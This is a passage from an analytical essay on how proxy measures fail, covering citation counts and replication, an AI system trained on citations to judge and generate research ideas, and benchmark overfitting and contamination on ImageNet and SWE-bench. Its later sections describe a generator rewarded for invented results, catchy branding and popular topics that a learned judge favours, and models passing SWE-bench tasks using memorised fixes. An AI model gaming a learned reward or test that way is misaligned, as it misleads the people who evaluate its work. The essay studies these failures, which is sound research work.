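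Raff also found 139 papers in the published data and could not work out how to get down to 80. The prediction-market filter probably explains the difference, since 139 is the sum of all 100 psychology replications, the 18 in economics and the 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. He ran six simple regressions on the larger set, varying the method, the citation database and whether he added medical papers. None showed a citation advantage for papers that failed to replicate, and the results ranged from no relationship to a strong advantage for papers that replicated. Raff attributed this variation to pooling fields with very different citation rates. He then built a model that follows citations year by year and lets the effect differ between fields. With it, he found no relationship in psychology, economics or social science, but more citations for replicable papers in medicine and, in a separate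 dataset, machine learning.

Other work on psychology also finds no clear gap. Arslan and Eleftheriadou (2019), in *Revised*, a blog analysis of 99 studies from the psychology project, found 8% fewer citations for the replicated studies, which is well within chance. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analyzed 190 replication attempts, 80 of which succeeded. Their data were 13 times as likely if citations had no relationship with replication as if they had one. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone, though they report that the pooled result holds when they add the remaining psychology papers. The 153-citation figure therefore probably comes mostly from the 39 papers from economics, *Nature* and *Science*, 15 of which failed to replicate.

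In systems biology, by contrast, models that other researchers could reproduce had on average 3.4 more citations than models they could not, according to *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*, which used data from 2013 to 2020. This result is about reproduction, not replication on new data. Together with Raff's machine-learning result, it suggests that soundness may affect citations more where citing a paper often means using its method or model, since people can't build on a model that doesn't run. None of these studies tests that explanation.

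### Citations after a failed replication

Published replication failures give a rough test of whether truth affects citations, because they give readers new evidence about whether a finding is true without making its topic less interesting. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and those that replicated after the replication projects came out. Only 12% of the later papers they read that cited a failed finding acknowledged the failure. The figure was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers and 9% in economics.

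Later estimates of how much a failed replication reduces citations of the original study range from no effect to a modest one. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and found that failure reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to success, which he could not distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, likewise found that citations adjusted little after 95 replications. In economics, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, found that critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when a comment identified substantive problems.

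Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found the largest effect, in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations with its own earlier trend. Average predicted citations after the failure were 20.8 per year, compared with 24.1 had it not happened, a 14% decline that grew over time. Using each paper as its own control avoids comparing interesting papers with dull ones, but Clark and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as the wider criticism of psychology's methods in those years. Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, papers would keep most of their citations after losing much of their evidential support.

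### Agreement with expert ratings

The best evidence for citations comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of experts periodically grade research from British universities. The panels give each paper one to four stars for "originality, significance and rigour". For *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022), Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues had temporary access to the individual scores from the 2021 exercise. They compared the scores of 87,739 journal articles in 34 fields with citation counts adjusted for field and year.

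The correlation was positive in every field, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57 in chemistry. Mathematics had 0.35. Correlations were consistently strong in physics, biology and medicine, weakest in the arts and humanities, and mostly in between in the social sciences and engineering. The earlier exercise, in 2014, gave a similar ordering, with about 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology. It also showed that recent papers are harder to judge by their citations. The review *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) gives an overall correlation of 0.38 for papers that were about six years old at the time of the exercise and 0.15 for papers published the year before it.

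In 11 of the REF's 34 panels, assessors who disagreed could consult citation data, which may have raised the correlations a little. Other features of the REF lower them, since each assessor had about 370 outputs to score, which adds noise to the ratings, and academics submitted what they thought was their best work, which narrows the range of quality.

These ratings are compatible with the replication results, because two of the panels' three criteria, originality and significance, have little to do with whether a finding is true. A surprising result that later fails to replicate could have scored well on both. Prestige may also raise both ratings and citations. In *What is the impact of a research publication?*, Fazel and Wolf (2017) compared 15 metrics with the 2014 ratings in psychiatry, clinical psychology and neurology. Most correlations were weak to moderate, and the strongest was with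 a measure of the journal's rank.

### Noise in the ordinary range

The regressional test needs a second measure with independent errors, so a second citation count is unsuitable. In the psychology project, Google Scholar and Scopus counts correlated at 0.97, and Scopus counts before and after 2015 correlated at 0.93. A paper that got extra citations because of its topic or its authors' reputation keeps getting them, so the second count repeats the errors of the first. Expert ratings are a better check, though not fully independent.

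If score equals value plus noise, as in the earlier model, the squared correlation between score and value is 1/(1 + s²). Taking the ratings as the value, chemistry's correlation of 0.57 implies that the noise in citations has about twice the variance of quality. In mathematics, the ratio is about seven. A paper whose citations are two standard deviations above its field's average should therefore have a rating only about 1.1 standard deviations above average in chemistry, and 0.7 in mathematics. Some of this shortfall is due to noise in the ratings, so the true shortfall in quality is probably somewhat smaller.

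Thelwall and colleagues' results also provide a test for extremal error, and they show no clear break in the relationship between citations and ratings. In every field with a correlation above 0.1, average ratings rise almost in a straight line with the logarithm of citations, up to the most cited papers. Still, the 25 most cited articles did not all have four stars in any of the 34 fields, and in most fields their average was below 3.5. Judged against experts' ratings, citations behave much as the regressional model predicts. They overstate the quality of the top papers, but a higher count still means a better paper on average.

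### Selecting the top half and the top 1%

Replication could be different, because interesting results may both attract citations and be less likely to hold up. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of papers report surprising findings, of which 30% would replicate, and the rest report ordinary findings, of which 60% would. A paper's citation score is the logarithm of its citation count, scaled so that scores for each kind of paper have a standard deviation of 1, and these scores are normally distributed. Ordinary findings that wouldn't replicate have an average score of 0. Being surprising adds 1.5 to the average, and being replicable adds 0.2, because some readers recognize good work.

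| Papers selected by citations | Share with surprising findings | Share that would replicate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 57% |
| Top half | 18% | 58% |
| Top 10% | 45% | 53% |
| Top 1% | 80% | 45% |

(The starting rate of 57% is close to the 55% of claims that replicated in a large recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).)

Using citations to discard the worst half of the papers would work slightly better than chance, but using them to find the best 1% would work much worse than chance, because four in five of those papers report surprising findings. Citations are still a useful guide within each kind of paper. Among the top 1%, 74% of the ordinary findings and 38% of the surprising ones would replicate, both above the average for their kind. If the committee could tell which papers were surprising, it could therefore fix the problem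 by comparing them only with one another.

The evidence that real citations follow the pattern the extremal test is meant to detect is suggestive at best. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found their largest citation gap among papers in *Nature* and *Science*, which had already passed the strictest selection. Dougherty and Horne found that psychology findings rated more surprising replicated less often, but their Bayes factor, which compares the evidence for a relationship with the evidence for none, did not clearly favor either.

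Replications of the most cited papers are also scarce. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found eligible replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited clinical studies.

### Routes to citations that bypass truth

Interest can also produce causal failure, but only if someone acts to raise it. In the example, an author who gives an ordinary finding a more startling title and press release might add 1.5 to its citation score, while its chance of replicating stays at 60%. An author who switches to surprising hypotheses gets the same 1.5 increase, but the chance of replicating falls to 30%.

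There are many possible routes of the first kind. Dougherty and Horne list features that correlate with higher citation counts but may have nothing to do with quality, including title length, the size of the author's social network and social media use. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers, and only secondarily for their validity. The small response to failed replications fits that view.

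None of this evidence passes the causal test, because these researchers only observed papers and did not raise anyone's citations. Short titles, for example, may correlate with citations because better authors write better titles. In this research, no one has randomly assigned titles, topics or publicity and then checked how well the findings replicated.

### Citation gaming

The clearest adversarial cases are citation rings, whose members agree to cite one another, and purchased citations. Self-citation is milder and open to every author. Arslan and Eleftheriadou found that psychology papers that failed to replicate had received about 9 self-citations each before 2015, and those that replicated had received about 8. The difference could be due to chance, and total counts were around 50 in both groups. Most self-citation is legitimate, since researchers build on their own work, and there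 is no sign in these figures that researchers with weak findings inflate their counts this way more than others do.

Citation rings and purchased citations could escape such averages because they involve few papers. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that only 1.3% of psychology articles get more than 50 citations within three years, while nearly 40% get five or fewer. If one paper in 200 bought 60 citations, the field's average would rise by only 0.3, and its correlation between citations and quality would hardly change. But the buyers would make up more than a quarter of all papers with more than 50 citations. Gaming on this scale would distort individual records and lists of top papers but barely change the rest of the distribution.

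### The leading type among competing scientists

Any ranking of the types is an interpretation, but regressional error probably matters most when many scientists compete for citations and committees only select among the results. The large British samples provide fairly secure evidence that it accounts for most of the gap between citations and expert ratings in every field. It also describes the psychology results reasonably well. Citations there depend on interest, reputation and topic, which act like heavy noise when citations are used to judge whether a finding is true. Manheim and Garrabrant class an ignored cause of this kind as worsened regressional error.

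Noise alone can weaken the relationship between citations and replication but can't reverse it. If failed findings really do get more citations, a second mechanism must be at work at the most prestigious journals, and extremal failure through interest is the best candidate. That conclusion is much less certain, because it rests mainly on 39 papers and Raff's re-analysis does not support it. To test it, researchers would need to replicate a random sample of papers from across one field's citation range, including papers from ordinary journals, and get independent ratings of how surprising each finding was.

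Adversarial failure has the least direct evidence, but how much of the problem it explains depends on whether ordinary ambition counts as adversarial. A scientist who picks a fashionable question because a promotion committee counts citations is responding to the measure, though not cheating. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this is an adversarial failure driven by incentives, and it works by attracting readers' interest. Causal failure would matter more if someone tried to raise citations directly, for example by training an AI system on citation counts to propose research ideas.

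## A model trained on citation counts to propose research ideas

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system trained on citation counts to propose research ideas. This training optimizes for citations much more directly than a promotion committee does. The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and a paper's impact as its expected total number of citations. The system, first released in March 2026 and later revised, has two parts. Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which one has more citations. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of one paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Its training rewards the ideas that the Judge picks.

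### Training the Judge

The data come from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a preprint site. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and similar dates. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. For example, they would keep a pair with 10 and 2 citations but not one with 100 and 80. They ended up with 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

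They then trained several open language models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, on these pairs. For each pair, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a choice of paper. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), raises the probability of outputs that score above their group's average.

Matching by field and date removes two large sources of noise from raw citation counts. The labels are still noisy, since eight extra citations can easily be luck. But luck has no connection to the words of an abstract, so the model can't learn to predict it, and most of it should average out over 720,000 pairs. Text features that attract citations for reasons other than quality don't average out, and the model will learn to reward them because they help it predict citations.

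### How well the Judge predicts citations

Tong and colleagues showed each test pair to the model twice, in both orders, and counted the pair as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
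| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewer scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, as scored by the company Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the first test, the trained model did slightly better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%.

Two further tests check whether the Judge merely recognizes famous groups or popular topics. One has 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and come from the same subfield and three-month period. The other has 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy on both by 8 to 12 percentage points.

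Most of these tests use clear-cut cases. Pairs in the main test differ by at least 32 citations and at least 50%, a stricter rule than for the training data. The ICLR pairs come from the top and bottom tenth of submissions by reviewer score, and their scores typically differ by about 6 points on a 10-point scale. An accuracy of 88.5% on such pairs is weak evidence that the model can choose between two competent submissions.

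Memory could also help with older papers, because a language model may have read about their later success. In one example, the Judge's reasoning about a 2018 software library included the claim that it had more than 10,000 citations by 2025. Tong and colleagues therefore ran a check on 194 pairs of papers published after the untrained model's release. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory can't explain the gain. However, these papers had been out for less than a year when the researchers counted citations, so the check measures early attention, not long-term impact.

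The written reasoning also shows which features the Judge relies on. The Judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than an academic paper on information extraction, giving "brand power" as one reason. It also picked a report on a language model that claimed to match a leading competitor over a paper with formally verified proofs. Tong and colleagues praise the second choice for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield." Giving rigor less weight is sensible when predicting citations, but rigor is part of research value.

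### Training the Thinker

The Thinker started from Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Tong and colleagues gave it 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025 as starting points. For each paper, it wrote eight follow-up ideas, and the Judge compared every idea with each of the other seven. An idea's reward was the share of these comparisons that it won:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

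Here G is the number of ideas in the group, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

The reward depends only on how an idea compares with the others in its group. Eight ideas produce 28 comparisons and 28 wins, so the average reward in every group is 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. The average training reward therefore can't show whether the ideas are improving, even by the Judge's standard. In the gold-model experiments, by contrast, Gao and colleagues could track the proxy score as it rose and compare it with the true score.

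Tong and colleagues trained both sizes of Thinker with rewards from the 4-billion-parameter Judge, which scored 77.3% on the main test, rather than the Judge with 82.7% accuracy. On the biology preprints, the Judge they used scored 56.3%, only 3 points better than before training.

### What the win rates show

Tong and colleagues compared the Thinker with the base model it was trained from. Each proposed one idea for each of 200 papers held out of training, and three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair of ideas. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker won 81.5% of the votes, and 83.0% on 200 papers from later in 2025.

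Tong and colleagues also trained a Thinker using a judge with no citation training. This Thinker won 73.0% of the votes on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second, so between 60% and 75% of the gain over an even split came without citation training. Citation training probably did add something, since the win rates with it were 8.5 and 12.5 points higher, differences of roughly two and three standard errors. The untrained judge may already have been good at recognizing which research matters. It may also have rewarded a style of abstract that language models tend to rate highly. The win rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

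The voting models predicted which of two papers has the higher citation count, as the Judge did during training. Tong and colleagues tested this voting method on pairs of existing papers, and it was right 84.4% of the time. They could not test it on the generated ideas, because nobody has carried any of them out.

The results support the claim that a model can learn to predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two existing papers has clearly more citations. They also support the claim that training against the Judge produces ideas that other language models predict will be cited more than the base model's. They don't show that the ideas would get more citations or would work. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not fully reflect the ideas' potential impact.

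They also compared the Thinker's ideas with ideas from the three voting models. The Thinker won 61.0% of comparisons against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Whether language models share researchers' taste

Replacing human judges with language models matters less if the two have similar tastes. The best evidence on this comes from *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained idea generators to match the taste of particular judges. Three language models and two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each judge's ratings. They then tested how often each reward model ranked pairs of ideas in the order a given judge preferred.

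The language models gave similar ratings. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered 91% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's pairs correctly, but only 54% of the first researcher's and 46% of the second's, about what guessing would give. Reward models trained on each researcher's ratings ordered about 75% of the other researcher's pairs correctly. Two people are a small sample, and the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review, which the others were not. Still, agreement among three language models may be weak evidence that researchers would agree with them.

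The choice of evaluator also affects how good the ideas look. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a generator with a reward based on citations per year. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. GPT-4.1 judged 81.8% of the trained model's ideas impactful, and GPT-5.1 judged 19.9% impactful. All three evaluators rated the trained model above its base model, so it is clearer that training helped than how much it helped.

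*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) used the Judge as a starting point for predicting which proposals seven quantum-computing researchers would prefer, adapting it to each person with 15 examples. The Judge scored 0.644 on a measure that gives more weight to choices the researchers were confident about, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge and 0.693 for the paper's own starting point. With only 70 test comparisons, each gap amounts to a few choices. The Judge probably captures something researchers care about, but the test is too small to show how much.

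### From choosing papers to writing them

All the tests of the Judge involve selecting among existing papers, but training the Thinker intervenes on the text of the ideas. A feature that is a good sign of value in existing papers can stop being one when a generator can add it freely.

Suppose 20% of real papers report a large improvement over older methods in their abstracts. Of these, 60% prove useful to later researchers, compared with 30% of the rest, so 36% of all papers prove useful. A judge trained on these papers is right to favor abstracts that report a large improvement, because someone had to run the experiment to get that result. A generator can make the same claim without running anything. If it learns to do so in every abstract, the judge will predict that 60% of its ideas will prove useful, but the share that actually do won't change.

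Some of the Thinker's sample ideas include invented results. One proposes a new way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, and its abstract describes gains in mathematics, coding and science that nobody has measured. The base model's abstracts also contained invented results before this training, probably because the prompt asks for an abstract like a typical academic paper's. The training therefore didn't introduce the problem, though it could reward the most impressive inventions.

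A catchy name or a popular topic can also lead a judge to choose an idea. Gemini 3 Pro chose the same idea partly because it was "better-branded." The Thinker can also switch to any topic. In another example, it started from a paper on financial reasoning and proposed a system that adapts to live market data, while the base model proposed one that handles incomplete data. GPT-5.2 chose the Thinker's idea partly because the problem was of high current interest. Working on a popular problem may make an idea somewhat more valuable, since more people can use the result, but a catchier name does not.

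When a committee chooses among finished papers, interest is mostly a source of regressional error. But a generator trained on the Judge can learn to produce whatever attracts interest, which makes the failure causal.

Kale and colleagues criticize the Judge for a related reason. It learned from pairs of papers with different goals, which they say makes it sensitive to surface cues such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of the topic. They instead gave their reward model a research goal and an idea for reaching it, with experimental results removed. Because the goal is fixed, their generator can't switch to a more popular one. One of its sample ideas still claims state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks.

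Gu and colleagues tried to block these shortcuts. They warn that a generator may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature, or unsupported claims of completed experiments. Before scoring an idea, they had another language model rewrite it in neutral terms. A further model penalized weaknesses such as stating expected outcomes as established results.

They then removed each safeguard in turn and had one of the original judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, compare the resulting ideas. This resembles the gold-model experiments, because the training used only a reward model's imitation of Terra's judgments. Terra preferred the full system to the version without penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. It preferred the full system to the version without neutral rewriting in 45 of 76, which could be chance.

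The first result shows that a learned model of taste is a poor training target by itself. The penalties also cover novelty and feasibility, so they may have helped by adding useful information rather than by preventing shortcuts. The second result gives only weak evidence that wording matters. Both results rely on the judgment of a language model, Terra, so a shortcut that also fools Terra would go undetected.

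Gu and colleagues also compared their trained generator with its untrained base model. In one comparison, the base model wrote a single idea. In the other, it wrote eight and the reward model chose the best. Terra preferred the trained generator 60 times out of 76 in both, so choosing among eight ideas made no visible difference, while training on a similar reward model made a large one. This suggests that training produced kinds of ideas that the base model rarely writes, whether or not those ideas are better.

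None of these three newer projects tested its ideas by carrying them out. Fan and colleagues came closest to a real outcome by recording which proposals 20 researchers chose to inspect, refine or adopt. Rankings adapted to each researcher won 68% of the untied comparisons with a simpler method. These choices are evidence about what researchers want to work on, but they don't show which proposals would succeed. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models' overall judgments did not always predict the quality of research that people then carried out.

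### The likeliest leading type

Of the four types, causal failure is most likely the main one for the Thinker, but this is an interpretation, and nobody has measured the true value of its ideas. The other three probably matter less at the optimization pressure that Tong and colleagues applied.

Regressional error is certainly present, because the Judge predicts a noisy measure imperfectly. But the largest and most random part of the noise should average out in training. The remaining noise is mostly tied to features of the text, which the Thinker can imitate.

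Extremal failure is the main rival explanation. The Judge's training data contain no abstracts of studies that nobody has run, and the small Judge's weak result in biology suggests it does poorly on unfamiliar material. But the Thinker trained for only one pass through 4,000 papers, and its sample ideas read like ordinary abstracts. Longer training would make extremal failure more likely.

There is no sign of adversarial failure. The Thinker's prompt doesn't mention the Judge, and in the published examples the Thinker's reasoning is about the research problem, the title and the abstract. The risk would be greater if a funder used such a model to rank proposals, because applicants could revise their abstracts until the model ranked them higher.

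Researchers could measure part of the causal effect without carrying out any ideas. They could write several versions of the same idea that differ only in their names, stated confidence and claimed results. The idea has the same value in every version, so any change in the Judge's choice is an error. If, during training, the Thinker increasingly used the features that the Judge favored, that would show it was exploiting them.

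Finding out which type of failure has the largest effect would require carrying out the ideas. The Judge could first score each idea by the share of a fixed set of real abstracts that it beats. A research team would then test three groups of ideas with the same scores, without knowing where each idea came from: proposals by human researchers, the best of many ideas from the untrained base model, and ideas from the Thinker. If luck were the only problem, all three groups should fall short of their scores by about the same amount. If unfamiliar material were the main problem, both machine-written groups should do worse than the human proposals. If the Thinker had learned to win without adding value, its ideas should do worse than the base model's. If 60% of the base model's selected ideas worked and 45% of the Thinker's did, the team would need to test about 170 ideas from each to have an 80%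 chance of detecting the difference.

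## Benchmark gains by human research groups on ImageNet and SWE-bench

Unlike the Thinker's ideas, which nobody has carried out, a benchmark score comes from a method that someone has built and run. The score can still mislead, because many groups use the same test problems for years and adjust their methods in response to earlier scores. The ranking of methods on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, stayed almost intact through nearly a decade of such reuse. SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks from 2023, lost most of its value for comparing the best models in less than three years.

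### A second test set for ImageNet

On ImageNet, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Researchers train it on one set of photographs and usually report its accuracy on another 50,000. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns of regressional error when researchers keep choosing the model with the fewest test errors. This error is small if there are many test examples and researchers design all their models before testing any. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that the greater worry was adaptation, in which the results of early models shape the design of later ones.

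In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check whether gains on the original carried over to new images. They searched Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, for images uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers then viewed the images in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers sampled ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, for a total of 10,000.

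Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking barely changed. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, was 64th on both sets. The first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth-placed one rose to first, but their original scores differed by only 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error of the new set. A straight line fitted the results well:

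$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The slope of accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the old ones is greater than 1, so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that researchers had probably tuned on even more, the slope was 1.69.

### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues considered three possible sources of the drop: chance in the new sample, adaptation to the old test set, and a difference between the two sets of images. Chance could account for only about 1 point. If adaptation were the main cause, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their designers had seen more test results, but the later models lost slightly less.

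The scores were also sensitive to the choice of images. On the ten images per class that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original score, while on the matched set it was 11.8 points below. Workers had selected the images in both sets at high rates, and the researchers had checked the labels.

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching, which had introduced a regressional error. An image's selection frequency comes from a small number of workers, so it is a noisy measure. If the new pool contains more poor images than ImageNet did, an image that seven out of ten workers selected is more likely to be a poor one whose measured frequency was too high by chance. The new images were therefore harder than their measured frequencies suggested. After the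 researchers measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, discuss another possible cause, that the two sets differ in how many images have more than one valid label.

### Kaggle competitions

Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that adaptation had caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model, since an equal drop wouldn't change their ranking. Testing for this requires new data of exactly the same kind as the old. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, has such data. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants don't know which examples belong to which part.

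*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points, and it was about as often negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but each had a very small test set or a non-random split. In the four competitions with the most submissions, up to 35,000, even the top tenth of entries had public scores within about 1 point of their private ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggested using a test set of at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting. They did not study changes in rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores can swap many places by chance.

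Both studies are old, and their models are far simpler than today's, but their conclusion has held up for benchmarks of that kind. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still concludes that overfitting "was not the main issue", though it relies on the same evidence. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) adds results on automated search, in which a program tries many settings of a learning algorithm and keeps the best. In about 60% of runs, the setting the search ended with did at least as well on fresh data as any it had already tried.

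### What the preserved ranking implies

The top scores did not fall back towards the rest on the new images, so luck had contributed little to them. On a test set of 50,000 images, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.18 points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy.

The extremal test shows no break either, because the same line fits models from 35% to 83% accuracy. The new images did change the relationship between score and ability, but by a similar amount for every model. The test for causal failure compares early models with later ones that researchers had tuned more heavily. If tuning had raised only scores, the later models should have lost more on the new images. Kaggle's private scores come close to the adversarial test, since contestants cannot target examples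 they can't identify, and the gap between public and private scores was small.

A group that reported a 2-point gain on ImageNet had usually also gained about 2 points on similar photographs. The score was a poor guide to absolute accuracy, but it usefully showed which method was better. That is enough to make a benchmark gain useful evidence about a new method, though it is little evidence of whether the method was important.

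### Software repair graded by tests

SWE-bench contains 2,294 resolved issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. An automated grader runs tests from the human developers' fix, along with older tests that check whether the patch broke anything else. The model isn't shown the new tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

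Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies then cited it in most major model releases. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

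- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One fix had resolved three issues at once, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

These are shares of the hard tasks only. Across the whole benchmark, about 82 of 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated. If none of the flawed tasks were solvable without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models were close to that limit, and OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter from later release notes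 that the tests required but the issue did not specify.

### Answers in the training data

The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, and AI developers train models on the repositories that contain them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

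If a model can recall an answer, it has seen that answer, but this doesn't show that seeing it raised the model's score. SWE-bench's creators had argued that contamination mattered little because older issues were no easier than newer ones, and *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeated the argument. Comparing scores with those on newer benchmarks doesn't show whether contamination raised them either. Models that scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, but *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that the newer tasks are also longer and harder.

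A better test keeps the task but changes whatever a model might have memorized. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They kept the bugs and tests the same but renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does, and reworded the issue.

| Model | Original score | Disguised score | Fall (points) |
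|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The last row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it overstates the fall for the whole benchmark. Renaming alone accounted for 6.0 to 7.4 points of the fall in the other three models. Rewording the issue had almost no effect. The two closest models also swapped ranks, but the gaps between them before and after were both small enough to be due to chance.

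Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise made the tasks harder, using 110 issues from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. A fall in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the check can't exclude a real increase in difficulty. Some of the advantage that the disguise removed may also be useful, since a programmer who works on Django, one of the 12 projects, benefits from a model that knows where Django keeps its code.

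In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of prior exposure by removing tasks that a model had probably seen. They counted a task as seen if its repository was probably in the training data and the fix was still in the code at the training cutoff. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, the solution rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than 20% of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalization. The remaining tasks may not be comparable, though, because developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for many of them.

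*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a simpler kind of leak found in a 2024 study, where about a third of successful patches were for tasks whose issue text or comments already contained the solution.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had once accepted, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

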